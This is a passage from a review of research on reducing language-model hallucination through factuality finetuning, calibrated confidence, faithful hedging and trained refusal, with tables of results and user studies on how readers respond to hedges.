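| Plots | 68.6%, 55.2% | 70.9%, 59.2% | 52.0%, 45.2% |
| Medicine | 56.8%, 49.2% | 54.1%, 46.4% | 68.8%, 65.1% |

Biography training raised both models' precision on plots and medicine, but training on the tested subject always raised it more. For Mistral on plots, biography training gave about four fifths of the improvement that plot training did. In the other three cases, it gave about half the improvement that training on the tested subject did.

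Mistral's rise from 13.6% to 59.7% on plots is probably a poor guide to how much transfer to expect. Llama's gain of about six points is a safer one. Before training, Mistral scored less than a third as high as Llama on plots, with no obvious explanation, although the two were about level on the other subjects. Even crude training on plot summaries with claims deleted at random raised Mistral's score to 52.1%.

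After training on medicine, Llama's precision on plots fell by one point with the probe and by nine with the Wikipedia filter. The paper's conclusion that both filters improved precision across subjects is therefore slightly too strong.

Shorter answers could explain part of the transfer. The researchers matched the lengths of the training texts when comparing filters within a subject, but not across subjects. Multiplying the average number of claims by precision gives a rough count of correct and wrong claims before and after biography training.

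| Model and test | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, plots | 1.4 → 6.0 | 8.6 → 4.0 |
| Mistral, medicine | 23 → 13 | 43 → 11 |
| Llama 2, plots | 10 → 7 | 11 → 6 |
| Llama 2, medicine | 23 → 14 | 46 → 14 |

On medicine, both models avoided more than three errors for every correct claim they lost, which most readers would accept. On plots, Llama avoided only about one and a half errors per correct claim lost. Mistral's plot summaries contained as many claims as before, so brevity can't explain its gain there.

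The tests with random deletion also suggest that the models learned more than just to write shorter answers. Llama trained on randomly trimmed medical texts wrote about 13.5 claims per medical answer, with a precision of 41.2%. Llama trained on filtered biographies wrote about 28 claims per answer with a precision of 49.2%, although its training contained no medical texts. In the other three cases, the biography-trained model was also more precise than a model trained on randomly trimmed texts about the tested subject. The study doesn't include a closer control, such as a model trained on randomly trimmed biographies and tested on plots and medicine.

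The probe's advantage over the Wikipedia filter mostly failed to carry over to other subjects. On biographies, the probe led by 7.1 points for Mistral and 5.4 for Llama, but when the same models wrote about plots or medicine, it led by only 0.1 to 1.3 points. If the probe had taught the models a general sense of what they know, more of its advantage should have carried over. A preference for safe, general statements would carry over under either filter, and it may account for much of the gain.

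### Refusals mostly stayed with biographies

Refusal followed a different pattern from precision. The next table gives the share of prompts that the same models refused, again with Mistral first.

| Trained on | Tested on biographies | Tested on plots | Tested on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.2%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Biographies | 29.3%, 11.9% | 2.5%, 0.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
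| Plots | 44.5%, 44.6% | 32.2%, 7.4% | 0.7%, 0.4% |
| Medicine | 3.1%, 32.4% | 0.7%, 14.7% | 18.3%, 17.5% |

After being trained on biographies, Mistral refused 29.3% of biography prompts but only 2.5% of prompts about plots and none about medical terms. Llama also refused almost no prompts outside biographies. When trained on plots instead, both models refused nearly half of the biography prompts.

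The precision figures evidently leave refusals out, because a model that refused 29.3% of biographies could not reach 76.6% if refusals scored zero. The plot-trained Mistral's 70.9% on plots therefore excludes the third of its answers that were refusals, while the biography-trained model's 59.7% covers nearly all of its answers. The plot-trained model may have scored higher partly because it declined the hardest titles.

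The models may have refused so rarely because they knew something about nearly every plot and medical term. This is unlikely for Mistral on plots, because it refused 32.2% of the same test prompts when trained on plots, so the test included many titles that it had reason to refuse. It is more plausible for Llama, which refused only 7.4% of plots after training on them. Models trained on medicine refused about 18% of medical prompts, but this rate varied greatly between the three training runs, so it is weak evidence of how many terms were unknown.

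The wording of the refusals might also matter. A model trained to say it doesn't know much about a named person could associate that sentence with people. The study didn't test both wordings on the same subject, so it can't rule this out. But wording alone can't explain why the plot-trained models, which had learned only one wording, refused almost half of the biographies but less than 1% of the medical terms.

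A third possibility is that the prompts encouraged different behaviour. The biography prompt just asks for a bio. The medical prompt asks for an expert-level paragraph and adds "Include numerical details", which discourages refusing. Titles and medical terms also tend to be more informative than people's names. A model can guess something about the plot of *Animal Farm* from its title, but the name Ilse Brandvik suggests little beyond a nationality and a gender.

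Whatever the cause, the result complicates the fallback-answer account. If the fallback did not depend on the question at all, Mistral would have given it for unknown plots as well as unknown people. Its refusals seem to have depended at least on the kind of request.

### Refusing more and refusing better

A refusal rate shows how readily a model refuses, but not how well its refusals separate the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right.

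Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, and it refuses 10 of the 40 it can't answer and 3 of the 60 it can. Training that only makes it more willing to refuse might raise these numbers to 24 and 14. Training that makes it better at choosing which questions to refuse might raise the first to 24 and leave the second at 3. Someone who looked only at the 40 questions it can't answer would see the same improvement in both cases.

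*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports how often each model refused but not whether it refused the right people. The rates still give a hint. The plot-trained Llama refused 44.6% of biographies, compared with 11.9% for the biography-trained one. In at least 32% of cases, then, it declined to write a biography that the other model attempted. (For Mistral the figure is at least 15%.)

The plot-trained models wrote less precise biographies than the biography-trained models, at 68.6% against 76.6% for Mistral and 55.2% against 65.9% for Llama. If their extra refusals had been for the least familiar people, the biographies they did write should have been relatively easy to get right. Poorer selection of claims within each biography could also explain the difference, but these figures provide no evidence that the extra refusals were well chosen.

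### Stated confidence on other subjects

The same distinction applies when a model states its confidence as a number. Its stated confidence can fall overall without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* measures these two changes separately.

The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on university-level exam questions, school mathematics and trivia. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most common one. They then measured how often answers with that much agreement were right, added a little random noise, and trained the model to state the result as its confidence. On exam questions, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to a confidence of only 35%.

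The two measures are calibration error and discrimination. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Lowering every confidence by the same amount can greatly reduce calibration error but leaves discrimination unchanged.

The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's results after training on one kind of question at a time. Each cell gives discrimination, then calibration error in percentage points.

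| Trained on | Tested on exams | Tested on mathematics | Tested on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.52, 61 | 0.53, 75 | 0.75, 41 |
| Exams | 0.68, 5 | 0.61, 16 | 0.78, 4 |
| Mathematics | 0.62, 8 | 0.76, 4 | 0.71, 10 |
| Trivia | 0.55, 20 | 0.63, 38 | 0.83, 8 |

On average, training on a different kind of question reduced calibration error about four fifths as much as training on the tested kind, but improved discrimination less than a third as much. For Llama, the proportions were roughly a half and a quarter. Lower overall confidence therefore transferred to other kinds of question much more easily than the ability to recognise errors.

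Lower confidence was bound to improve calibration on these tests, because the untrained model usually stated a confidence of around 90% but answered only 21% to 49% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was low partly because the researchers had removed many questions to which it always gave the same answer. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the untrained model was right 81% of the time. After training on all three kinds of question, its calibration error there rose from 10 to 18 points, probably because it had become too cautious.

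Training on the three kinds together improved discrimination on unfamiliar subjects, from 0.67 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones. These gains are modest, but a general drop in confidence could not have produced them.

Training a model to choose which of two questions it is more likely to get right didn't reliably improve its stated confidence, but combining this with training on stated confidence helped. On the medical questions, GPT-4.1 mini's discrimination was 0.69 after training on choices alone, 0.75 after training on stated confidence alone and 0.79 after training on both. Llama's stated confidence also benefited from the combination, but its choices between questions were slightly worse than after training on choices alone.

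None of these tests involved long answers. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on short answers and tested it on biographies, but they measured its internal uncertainty, not its wording. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions about short passages, with a penalty for confidence in wrong words. An uncertainty score based on the probabilities of several sampled answers then identified poor biographies with a discrimination of 0.74, compared with 0.51 after ordinary fine-tuning. Another score, based on differences in meaning, improved only from 0.53 to 0.54. Better internal scores help readers only if the model or the developer tells them how uncertain the answer is.

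### One question is enough to shift refusal

A model's willingness to refuse can change after very little training. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, on a single question. The question is how much a 36-minute payphone call costs if the price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, but it omits the price of the first 16 minutes.

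The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy stays fixed and has an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The other has no instruction. It writes 32 attempts at the payphone question, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of the instructed copy. At each point in the text, the quantity to minimise is

Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)),

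where the sum runs over every possible next word w, p is the probability from the copy in training, and q is the probability from the instructed copy. The sum is zero when the two agree. It is large when the copy in training favours a word that the instructed copy considers unlikely, such as the start of an invented price. Li and Gu repeat this step ten times, without telling the model the right answer or even that the question is unanswerable.

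They tested the models on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science. The table shows the results for the model with 4 billion weights.

| Qwen3-4B | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions, once each | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
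| Trained on the payphone question | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

The payphone-trained model correctly refused about 158 more questions than the untrained model and gave 12 fewer right answers. The behaviour also carried over to distant subjects such as graduate-level science, where the share of unanswerable questions it refused nearly tripled, to 72.5%. A model twice the size did about as well overall. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, refused only 64.1% of the unanswerable questions, fewer than when it just had the instruction in its prompt.

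The effect depended on the missing price. When Li and Gu restored it and repeated the training, the model refused 45.8% of unanswerable questions, about the same as before training. Training also helped when the question involved no mathematics. Five invented questions without any numbers, such as one asking which option an unstated rule had selected, raised the share of correct decisions over all 744 questions from 66.9% to an average of 80.7%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone question.

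Li and Gu then tested whether the model had become better at detecting missing information. They fitted probes to the untrained model's internal activity to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The probes' average discrimination was 0.957 on the untrained model and 0.955 on the trained one, so the signal had hardly changed.

After training, the model was much less likely to answer a question when its written reasoning had identified a problem. Before training, its reasoning identified a problem in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still answered 135 of those 316. In one case, it noted that a question about the cost of physical therapy didn't give the number or length of the sessions, then assumed one hour a week and answered $750. After training, its reasoning identified a problem in 356 questions, and it answered only 16 of those.

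The training mainly made the model more willing to refuse. This led to much better decisions because the untrained model had refused far less often than its own reasoning justified. Such training can therefore be useful even if it doesn't improve the model's ability to detect problems, though how useful depends on how good that ability already is.

These questions test whether a model detects missing information in the question, rather than gaps in its own knowledge. "When was Ilse Brandvik born?" is a complete question, so a model can't tell from the wording that it lacks the answer. Li and Gu found that longer training on a single question gradually increased wrongful refusals on hard science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a gap in the question. They also note that their method can't correct factual errors that even the instructed copy fails to detect.

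Such errors are common in biographies, where models have a much weaker signal to act on. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a model's measured uncertainty only weakly predicted which claims were wrong. A model made more willing to refuse would therefore lose many more correct answers than the 12 that Qwen3-4B lost.

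## Matching hedges to the model's own confidence

A model can report its uncertainty accurately even when that uncertainty is a weak guide to the truth. Faithfulness, a measure that Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024, tests only the accuracy of this report, by comparing how decisively a model words an answer with how consistently it repeats that answer. Developers can therefore train for faithfulness without knowing which answers are true.

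### Scoring a hedge against ten more answers

Suppose a model generates the claim that Ilse Brandvik taught at the University of Bergen. When the model is asked ten more times, the answers are Bergen five times, Oslo three times, Trondheim once and just "a Norwegian university" once. The four Oslo and Trondheim answers contradict the claim, but the vague one doesn't, so the model's confidence in Bergen is 0.6.

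If the model's confidence is 0.6, a flat statement, which has a decisiveness of 1, is 0.4 too decisive, so its faithfulness is 0.6. "She probably taught at Bergen" scores 0.9, because a reader might take it to mean a 70% chance, which is only 0.1 too high.

A plain average of these scores favours models that are rarely unsure. A model with an average confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8 even if it never hedged. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and gave each group equal weight, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5.

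One study tested five Google and OpenAI models of the time on Natural Questions and on PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, many about obscure people and works. It scored how well the models' hedging matched their confidence. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but nearly all the other scores stayed below 0.6. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and stated others without hedging even though those answers varied when the question was repeated.

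The grouped score is too kind to blanket hedging. Suppose every answer has the same decisiveness d. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2.

This gives 0.5 when d is 1, but 0.75 when d is 0.5, so a model that added "it is possible" to every answer would score higher than any model in the 2024 test. Only a score well above 0.75 is enough on its own to show that a model hedges the right answers.

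### Teaching a model to describe its own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, build training data from a model's repeated answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, samples ten answers to each question and checks how many of the other nine are consistent with each one. It then adds a hedge to each answer from a nine-step scale, which runs from "impossible" when 10% or less of the others are consistent with it to "certain" when more than 90% are. The scale follows research on how people interpret such words. The ten answers about Brandvik would produce these training examples.

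| Sampled answer | Consistent with | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen (five times) | 5 of 9 | It is likely that she taught at Bergen |
| Oslo (three times) | 3 of 9 | It is somewhat doubtful that she taught at Oslo |
| Trondheim (once) | 1 of 9 | It is almost impossible that she taught at Trondheim |
| A Norwegian university (once) | 9 of 9 | It is certain that she taught at a Norwegian university |

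These examples use the interwoven form, in which a second model works the hedge into the sentence. The appended form leaves the answer unchanged and adds a short sentence after it, as in "She taught at the University of Bergen. It is likely."

All ten answers go into the training data, so Bergen makes up half of the examples, as it did of the model's answers. If the data contained only Bergen, the model would learn to say Bergen every time, and "likely" would understate its confidence. The hedges stay accurate only if training leaves the mix of answers unchanged. Using the model's own answers should also avoid the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found when they trained models on unfamiliar facts.

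To check whether training had changed the mix of answers, the researchers sampled twenty answers per question before and after training and grouped them by meaning. The two mixes were very similar. The appended form changed the mix less than rewording the prompt did.

They trained three open-weight models on 5,654 PopQA questions. The table shows the grouped faithfulness score and accuracy for the largest, OLMo 2 13B.

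| OLMo 2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52, 23.6% | 0.53, 44.7% | 0.53, 66.1% |
| Told to hedge | 0.58, 24.9% | 0.60, 48.0% | 0.59, 69.2% |
| Trained, appended | 0.73, 23.1% | 0.74, 41.1% | 0.74, 64.9% |
| Trained, interwoven | 0.78, 21.9% | 0.76, 41.4% | 0.77, 65.7% |

The improvement carried over almost fully to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, although these also consist of short factual questions. But the trained scores are close to the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging every answer. The model's use of the whole scale is better evidence that it hedged selectively.

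More than half of the interwoven answers on PopQA contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", which suggests that an answer is false rather than that the model doesn't know. For example, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley. If only one attempt in ten had produced Oslo, where Brandvik taught, the same scale would lead the model to call the true answer impossible or almost impossible. "I don't know, but one guess is Oslo" would express equally low confidence without denying the truth. The accuracy figures don't reflect this problem because they count an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it.

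### Rewarding faithful confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 to put a confidence score after each sentence. They mostly rewarded scores that matched the model's measured confidence, but also rewarded accuracy, calibration and correct formatting. Each model wrote several answers to each question, and training reinforced those that earned more than the group's average.

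The new step asks the model to predict how faithful its own scores are. Let f be the share of scores that are close to the measured confidence, and g the model's estimate of that share. The quality of the estimate is

Z = 1 − (g − f)².

If an answer is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose three of four scores in a text about Brandvik are faithful, so f is 0.75. An estimate of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and an estimate of 0.25 gives 1.75. The multiplier never drops below 1, so a poor estimate can't make the faithfulness part of the advantage negative.

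The researchers trained the models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets, including exam questions, competition mathematics and unanswerable problems. They used a revised faithfulness score that corrects for models whose confidence covers only part of the range, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those above. The table gives the score on PopQA and the average over the nine datasets not used in training.

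| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B: other sets | Qwen3-8B: PopQA | Qwen3-8B: other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-prediction | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With self-prediction, both models were nearly as faithful on unfamiliar tasks as on PopQA. Without it, Qwen improved on PopQA but became less faithful on other tasks than before training. Training on unanswerable mathematics problems instead of PopQA also worked, and the average score over the ten sets was about 0.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness.

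Some of the gain may come from the multiplier rather than from self-prediction. The multiplier nearly doubles the weight of faithful answers even when the model's estimate is mediocre, and the version without self-prediction lacked it. The choice of training questions also mattered. The main experiment used questions on which the model had rated its own faithfulness either very high or very low. When the researchers picked questions at random, Qwen's faithfulness averaged 0.76 and its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

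A separate model then turned the scores into phrases suited to the reader. Average faithfulness stayed almost unchanged, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. A developer can change the style of the hedges this way without retraining.

Faithfulness may carry over more easily than the ability to spot errors because a model doesn't need new facts to tell whether it would repeat an answer. This result is more encouraging than those from biography training, although none of the ten tests involved writing biographies.

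It is hard to measure the confidence that a model's hedges should match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), by Gani, Meskin and colleagues, applied three ways of estimating confidence to the written reasoning of seven models. The same text could look faithful by one estimate and unfaithful by another. A model trained to match its hedges to the consistency of its repeated answers may therefore still misreport its confidence by another measure. The study also found that training a model to reason did not by itself make it express its confidence more faithfully.

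### A confidence score for every claim

Measuring consistency is harder for a biography, because repeated answers may mention different facts. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to give each claim a confidence score. They train the scores against whether the claims are true instead of how consistent they are, so their method is a form of calibration. The model reasons about the question and lists its claims with their scores. It then writes a final answer from the claims that score at least 0.8 and shows the reader those scores.

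Training begins with examples of this format. An automatic checker looks up each claim on the web, and a larger model corrects the confidence scores to fit the results. Reinforcement learning then discourages claims that are irrelevant, impossible to check or inconsistent with the model's reasoning.

The calibration stage uses preference pairs in which both answers make the same claims, but the preferred one has corrected confidence scores and corrected reasoning about confidence. For example, if the model gives Bergen a confidence of 0.9, the preferred answer might give it 0.1. Because the two answers differ only in how they treat confidence, the model learns from that difference.

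A last round of reinforcement learning improves the claims themselves. Each true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. This applies the penalty threshold to one claim at a time. The updates skip the words and numbers that express confidence, to preserve what the model learned in the calibration stage.

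The training questions, on topics such as how credit-card interest works, came from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). A model wrote them, using real chatbot requests and part of LongFact as examples, so LongFact is close to the training material. Biographies and FactBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations, were outside it.

The table shows precision and discrimination (how well confidence separates true claims from false ones) for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers calculated the untrained model's confidence from its word probabilities.

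| | LongFact | FactBench | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision before the calibration stage | 83.7% | 78.1% | 49.2% |
| Precision after the calibration stage | 89.8% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Precision after all stages | 90.2% | 84.4% | 65.9% |
| Discrimination, untrained | 0.591 | 0.541 | 0.691 |
| Discrimination after all stages | 0.669 | 0.667 | 0.676 |

Most of the improvement on biographies came during the calibration stage, although that stage taught the model to change its confidence, not its claims. The most likely reason is that more false claims fell below 0.8 confidence and were left out of the final answer. Discrimination on biographies was slightly lower than before training. The model had learned to write down a signal that its word probabilities already contained, which helps readers but doesn't improve the signal.

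Liu and Wang report that their method beats the one by Chen and colleagues by 40% on biographies, with a precision of 65.9% against 47.1%. However, they took the second figure from the earlier paper, which used a harsher evaluation. The same untrained Llama scored 25.9% in that evaluation and 45.7% in Liu and Wang's. Chen and colleagues' method improved on the untrained model by 21 percentage points and Liu and Wang's by 20, so the comparison doesn't show that either is better.

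Chen and colleagues' method also increased the number of correct claims per biography from 10.3 to 14.8. Their reward compares each answer with the original model's, because scoring facts alone encouraged true but irrelevant answers. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes generated a disclaimer that it had few details about his work, followed by facts about immigration law. Liu and Wang measured completeness only on a separate collection, so it's unclear how many correct claims their filter removed from biographies.

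### Why one reward for truth and confidence failed

Liu and Wang also tried training for true claims and good calibration at the same time. If z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and p is the stated confidence, the reward for each claim was

z + 1 − (z − p)² − 0.6.

The squared term should encourage the model to be less confident in false claims, but about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. When the confidence score p is 1, the calibration part of the reward, 1 − (z − p)², equals z, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The reward was then counting true claims twice, and its two parts rose and fell together during training.

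Like the log score, the formula still gives a model the best expected score when it reports its confidence honestly, but here the gain from doing so was small. If 84% of a model's claims are true, lowering its stated confidence in every claim from 100% to 84% would raise the average reward by only about 0.03 per claim. Replacing a false claim with a true one, both at full confidence, would raise the reward by 2.

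The model would earn a higher reward by separating true claims from false ones than by lowering every score equally, but it had little chance to learn this. Reinforcement learning compared whole answers that contained different claims, so differences in how many claims were true outweighed differences in how well the model had rated them. Comparing 16 answers at a time instead of four raised discrimination on FactBench only from 0.608 to 0.620. Using the same kind of reinforcement learning to reward calibration alone left it at 0.602. The preference pairs, which hold the claims fixed, raised it to 0.648.

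Liu and colleagues combined accuracy and faithfulness in one reward without this collapse. Most of their PopQA questions need only a single claim in the answer, which may make it easier to credit a good confidence score during training.

### Rewarding refusal instead

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give refusal its own score during training, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, where the developer chooses λ. They used training because warnings in the prompt had little effect. Eleven leading models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions in mathematics, medicine and science, even when the prompt set a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer.

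Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which some islanders always lie, others always tell the truth, and the model has to work out who is who. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model solved about 85% of the puzzles and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and declined 19.5%, leaving at most 3% wrong. Per 100 puzzles, that is about 12 fewer errors and seven or eight fewer right answers. The model declined about 60% of the harder puzzles but only about 10% of the easier ones, so it hadn't just become more likely to decline any puzzle, regardless of difficulty.

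Larger penalties made training less stable. With a penalty of 10, the refusal rate climbed to about 90% early in training before settling near 40%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up refusing everything.

The model could also solve many of the puzzles it refused. The researchers gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts at each puzzle, stopping at its first answer. It solved 92.5% of the puzzles and declined only 0.5%. Of the puzzles it first refused but later answered, it got about four in five right. With a graded hedge, it could have offered the reader a candidate answer on the first attempt.

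Repeating a question about Brandvik's birth year would often just produce another guess, because the question, unlike a puzzle, doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. The study trained and tested one small model on the same kind of puzzle, so it shows that a model can learn when to refuse within a single task, but not that the refusals would transfer to factual questions.

### When the model is confidently wrong

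If all ten repeated answers had named Bergen, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would have taught the model to say "It is certain that she taught at Bergen." That sentence would be faithful to the model's confidence but false, and the words "It is certain" would make it more misleading than a plain statement. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent such errors.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call errors that the model is itself confident about "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can remove them. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence, so an error with a suitable hedge would not count. Honest mistakes would still count, and the definition doesn't make them any less harmful.

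Their stronger reply is that refusal fails in the same case, because a model that is sure of Bergen won't decline to answer either. When the model does have doubts, refusing also discards right answers, all of which hedging would keep with a warning attached. In their review of earlier studies, discrimination on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a discrimination of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by refusing, it would have to give up 52% of its right answers. Even with a discrimination of 0.85, it would lose about 28%.

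That defence works only if the warning is informative, and a faithful warning may not be. After training with self-prediction, Llama averaged 0.84 for faithfulness over the ten test sets, and 41% of its answers were right. The average squared gap between its internal confidence and the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) was 0.26. Attaching "41% sure" to every answer would have given 0.41 × 0.59, or about 0.24, so the model's own confidence levels, taken as probabilities, were slightly less accurate than one fixed number. Qwen3-8B did better, with 0.19 against about 0.25 for a fixed number.

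Developers can reduce this problem by checking how often answers with a given level of agreement are right. Suppose the answers that a model repeats nine times out of ten are right only half the time. A hedge matched to the model's own confidence would be "very likely", but one based on its accuracy would be "possible". This adjustment requires questions with known answers, and it may be wrong for other subjects. It also cannot identify which answers the model repeats ten times out of ten and still gets wrong.

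## How readers respond to hedges and refusals

Even an accurate hedge helps only if the reader notices it and acts on it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that tested whether 404 participants in the United States did so.

### Medical answers with random hedges

Participants could use any sources they liked to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The researchers adapted these from real Microsoft Copilot answers and chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

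One group saw only unhedged answers. For the other two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' final answers that were right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
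| Final answers that matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised readers' accuracy by about nine percentage points and reduced their agreement with the AI by about six. Impersonal hedges also raised accuracy and reduced agreement, but by too little to rule out chance. The group without AI was the most accurate and spent less time on each question than the group that saw unhedged answers (1.6 minutes versus 2.1).

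The hedges were random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. Participants must have become more accurate because they grew more careful with a system that was wrong half the time. If nine answers in ten had been right, the same caution might have made participants less accurate.

Participants did respond to individual hedges. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the web themselves when the answer had a hedge and 23% when it didn't. Most of those who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to find or understand the answer. A few suspected it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

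First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which a company might care about more than a gain in accuracy.

### A doubtful guess or no answer

Kalai and colleagues worry that readers will remember a guess but forget that it was uncertain, which is an argument for refusing. Band and colleagues argue that refusing withholds information the reader could have used. Kim and colleagues didn't test refusals, but their group without AI gives a rough idea of how people do when a system doesn't answer. The next table shows how often participants answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right.

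| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Unhedged answer, in the group with no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Unhedged answer, in the first-person group | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Unhedged answer, in the impersonal group | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The results support arguments for both refusing and hedging. People who saw an answer with a first-person hedge were still misled more often than people who saw no answer if the AI was wrong, but they were about 11 points more accurate if it was right.

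Which effect matters more depends on how often the hedged answers are right. If p is the chance that an answer is right, a first-person hedge leads to more correct decisions than no answer when

89.2p + 52.0(1 − p) > 77.9p + 64.7(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 53%. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the first-person group in the same way shows that leaving out the hedge is better once p is above about 74%. On these figures, a system should withhold answers it is less than 53% sure of, hedge those between 53% and 74%, and state the rest plainly.

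The exact thresholds are unreliable because the breakdown was exploratory and used only four questions of each kind. With the impersonal wording, the same calculation gives no range in which hedging is best. Participants could also search the web, and they had an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer. A doubtful guess from the model is more useful to someone who wants Ilse Brandvik's birth year, can't find it elsewhere and is much less likely to guess it correctly.

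The table also doesn't support the concern that readers may trust a model's unhedged errors more when it hedges only some of its errors. Participants in the impersonal group corrected unhedged errors about as often as those who never saw a hedge, and participants in the first-person group corrected them more often.

All the hedges in this experiment came with a guess, so the results may not apply to LoGU's hedges, which don't give the reader a wrong year to remember.

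### Whether people stop noticing

A second argument for refusing is that people will start to skim over hedges if they see them often. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used questions about the capitals of little-known countries and were long enough to give some evidence on this.

In the first experiment, 25 people saw 106 questions, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on about 90% of replies that opened with certainty and about 10% of those that opened with doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain statements, so leaving out hedges had about the same effect as expressing certainty.

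Three further groups of 25 participants saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead scored zero. For one group, every right answer sounded certain and every wrong one sounded doubtful. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones.

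The other two groups each saw five misleadingly worded answers in the first 20 rounds. One group's were wrong but sounded certain, and the other's were right but sounded doubtful. The wording was accurate for the remaining 30 rounds.

| Misleading answers in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions over the first 20 rounds | Good decisions over the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 97% over all rounds |
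| Wrong but confident | 76% | 86% |
| Right but doubtful | 66% | 98% |

Unnecessary hedges did more harm than confident errors at first, but people recovered once the hedges became accurate. Participants relied on the confident errors 73% of the time, and the harm lasted. Participants who had seen confident errors also relied slightly more on doubtful answers, even though every doubtful answer they saw was wrong. This is a reason to prefer hedging a little too much to hedging too little, at least for people who find out when an answer was wrong.

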